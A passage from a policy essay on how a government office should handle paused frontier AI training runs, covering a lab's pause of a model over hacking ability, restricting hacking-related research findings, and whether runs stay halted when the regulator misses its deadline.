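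OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in August 2026 shows how much can continue during a pause. Perez reports that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused whatever internal work with Astra did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but it continued development.

Preparing the complete response also taught Brannock which data make a model better at hacking, because it trained small models with and without the security reports to explain the high success rate. A drug company that studies a side effect is unlikely to want a stronger one, but hacking ability has military and commercial value. The Office should require Brannock to restrict access to these results and bar it from using them to improve other models.

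Banning all small-scale research would be much harder, because outsiders could not easily detect violations and the ban would also stop work on better security and testing.

### If the Office misses its deadline

If June 20 passes without a decision, the law could keep the run halted until the Office replies, as FDA's rule does for a trial on hold, or it could let stage 1 begin.

| | Stay halted | Resume |
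|---|---|---|
| If the next stage is safe | Brannock and its future users lose time, and its rivals gain | Brannock and its users benefit |
| If the next stage is dangerous | The public stays protected | The public bears the risk |
| Brannock's incentive | Send a short, clear response | Send more than the Office can read in 30 days |
| The Office's incentive | It can put off a difficult decision | It must decide, or object on weak grounds to gain time |
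| Effect of cutting the Office's budget | Restarts take longer | Runs resume without review |

Congress has faced a similar choice over the sale of new drugs. Under the 1938 drug law, according to *Certified Safe*, a company could start selling a new drug if FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress gave FDA 180 days and required its approval before a drug could be sold.

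A simple calculation shows when it is better to stay halted. Let p be the chance that the next stage would cause serious harm, H the cost of that harm, and D the cost of a needless delay. Staying halted has the lower expected cost when

p × H > (1 − p) × D, or p > D/(D + H)

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the delay, the run should stay halted whenever p is above about 1%. It would be hard to show that p is below 1% for a model that has just reached twice a safety limit. The answer could be different for a run that had never failed a test.

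The main objection is that officials could stop a company indefinitely by doing nothing. Perez proposes that emergency orders expire after a short period unless the regulator shows again that they are necessary. Each order would also have to set the conditions for resuming and name who can certify that the developer has met them. However, if an order expired because of a staff shortage, a dangerous run could restart without anyone having judged it safe.

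A compromise would keep the run halted but put pressure on the Office to respond. If the Office missed the 30-day deadline, the case would go automatically to a senior official outside the review team, who would have five days to give a decision with published reasons. If that official also failed to act, Brannock could ask a court to order a decision, but not a restart.

The default could also change as evidence accumulates. The first three stages should not begin until the Office answers. Stage 4, the last, adds only 25% more compute, and by then Brannock would have made three forecasts that the Office could check. If all three had been accurate and the security had held, it would be reasonable to let Stage 4 begin automatically after 30 days.
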